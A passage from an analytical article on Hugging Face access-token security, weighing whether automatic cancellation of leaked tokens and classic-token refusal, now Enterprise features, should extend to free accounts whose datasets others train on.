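The paid controls matter to people who train models only if the owners of popular datasets have them. Hugging Face names NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce among its customers in a guide to its Enterprise plan. NVIDIA, which published OpenCodeInstruct, probably has access to every control in the table. It may not have turned them on, since even an Enterprise organization accepts classic tokens by default.

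Other code datasets have less protection, or at least less that outsiders can confirm. Chaudhary published Code Alpaca from a personal account, and the Team and Enterprise controls apply only to organizations. CommitPackFT belongs to BigCode, a research project that Hugging Face started with the software company ServiceNow. The guide doesn't name BigCode as a customer, but it lists only examples, and Hugging Face could have given the project the paid features for free.

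The guide also says that in free organizations "everyone has access to everything", which Hugging Face presents as a reason to upgrade. This is an exaggeration, since some members can only read.

### Should free accounts get automatic cancellation?

Hugging Face reserves automatic token cancellation for Enterprise organizations, and it covered none of the 237 live write tokens that Truffle Security found in 2026.

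The case for extending it is that a leak can hurt people other than the token's owner. A company that pays for Enterprise protects its own repositories, but it may train its models on a dataset from a student's free account. If someone steals the student's token and alters the dataset, the company's plan doesn't help. The student has little reason to pay for a plan that mostly protects other people.

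Canceling newly leaked tokens would also take little extra work, because Hugging Face's scanner already finds and tests the tokens that free members push.

Searching files already on the Hub would cost more, though perhaps not very much for a company of Hugging Face's size. Ayrey writes that Truffle Security's entire scan of 7.6 petabytes cost less than the charges a thief could run up in a month with one top-tier AI service key. The highest monthly limit he mentions is $200,000. Hugging Face wouldn't have to download the data first, and could search only for its own tokens.

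Automatic cancellation can stop a member's program without warning, and a volunteer may be slower to fix it than a company with staff on call. It may also cancel read tokens that people published on purpose, for example so that students can run a class exercise. Hugging Face could avoid most of this second problem by canceling only tokens with write access, since hardly anyone would want strangers to have one.

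Automatic cancellation is more of a problem for tokens in scraped datasets. When a research group uploads millions of files from GitHub, cancellation could disable the tokens of hundreds of people who have never heard of the dataset. They would be annoyed, and some would contact Hugging Face for help. But strangers could already use those tokens, and these owners are the least likely to learn about the leak any other way.

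The disruption argument became much weaker when Hugging Face opened its cancellation endpoint. Anyone who finds a free member's leaked token can now cancel it without notice, and Hugging Face evidently considers that acceptable. It is hard to see why the company should not also cancel the tokens that its own scanner finds first. It still has a commercial reason not to, because automatic cancellation helps sell the Enterprise plan.

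Scanning the Hub would not be enough by itself, because it can't find a token on GitHub. Free organizations would also benefit from being able to refuse classic tokens, which would protect them wherever a member had leaked one. This would cost Hugging Face little, because the setting already exists, and administrators who didn't want to disrupt their members could leave it off. But it seems fair to charge for approval queues and service accounts, since they mainly help large organizations manage many people and programs.
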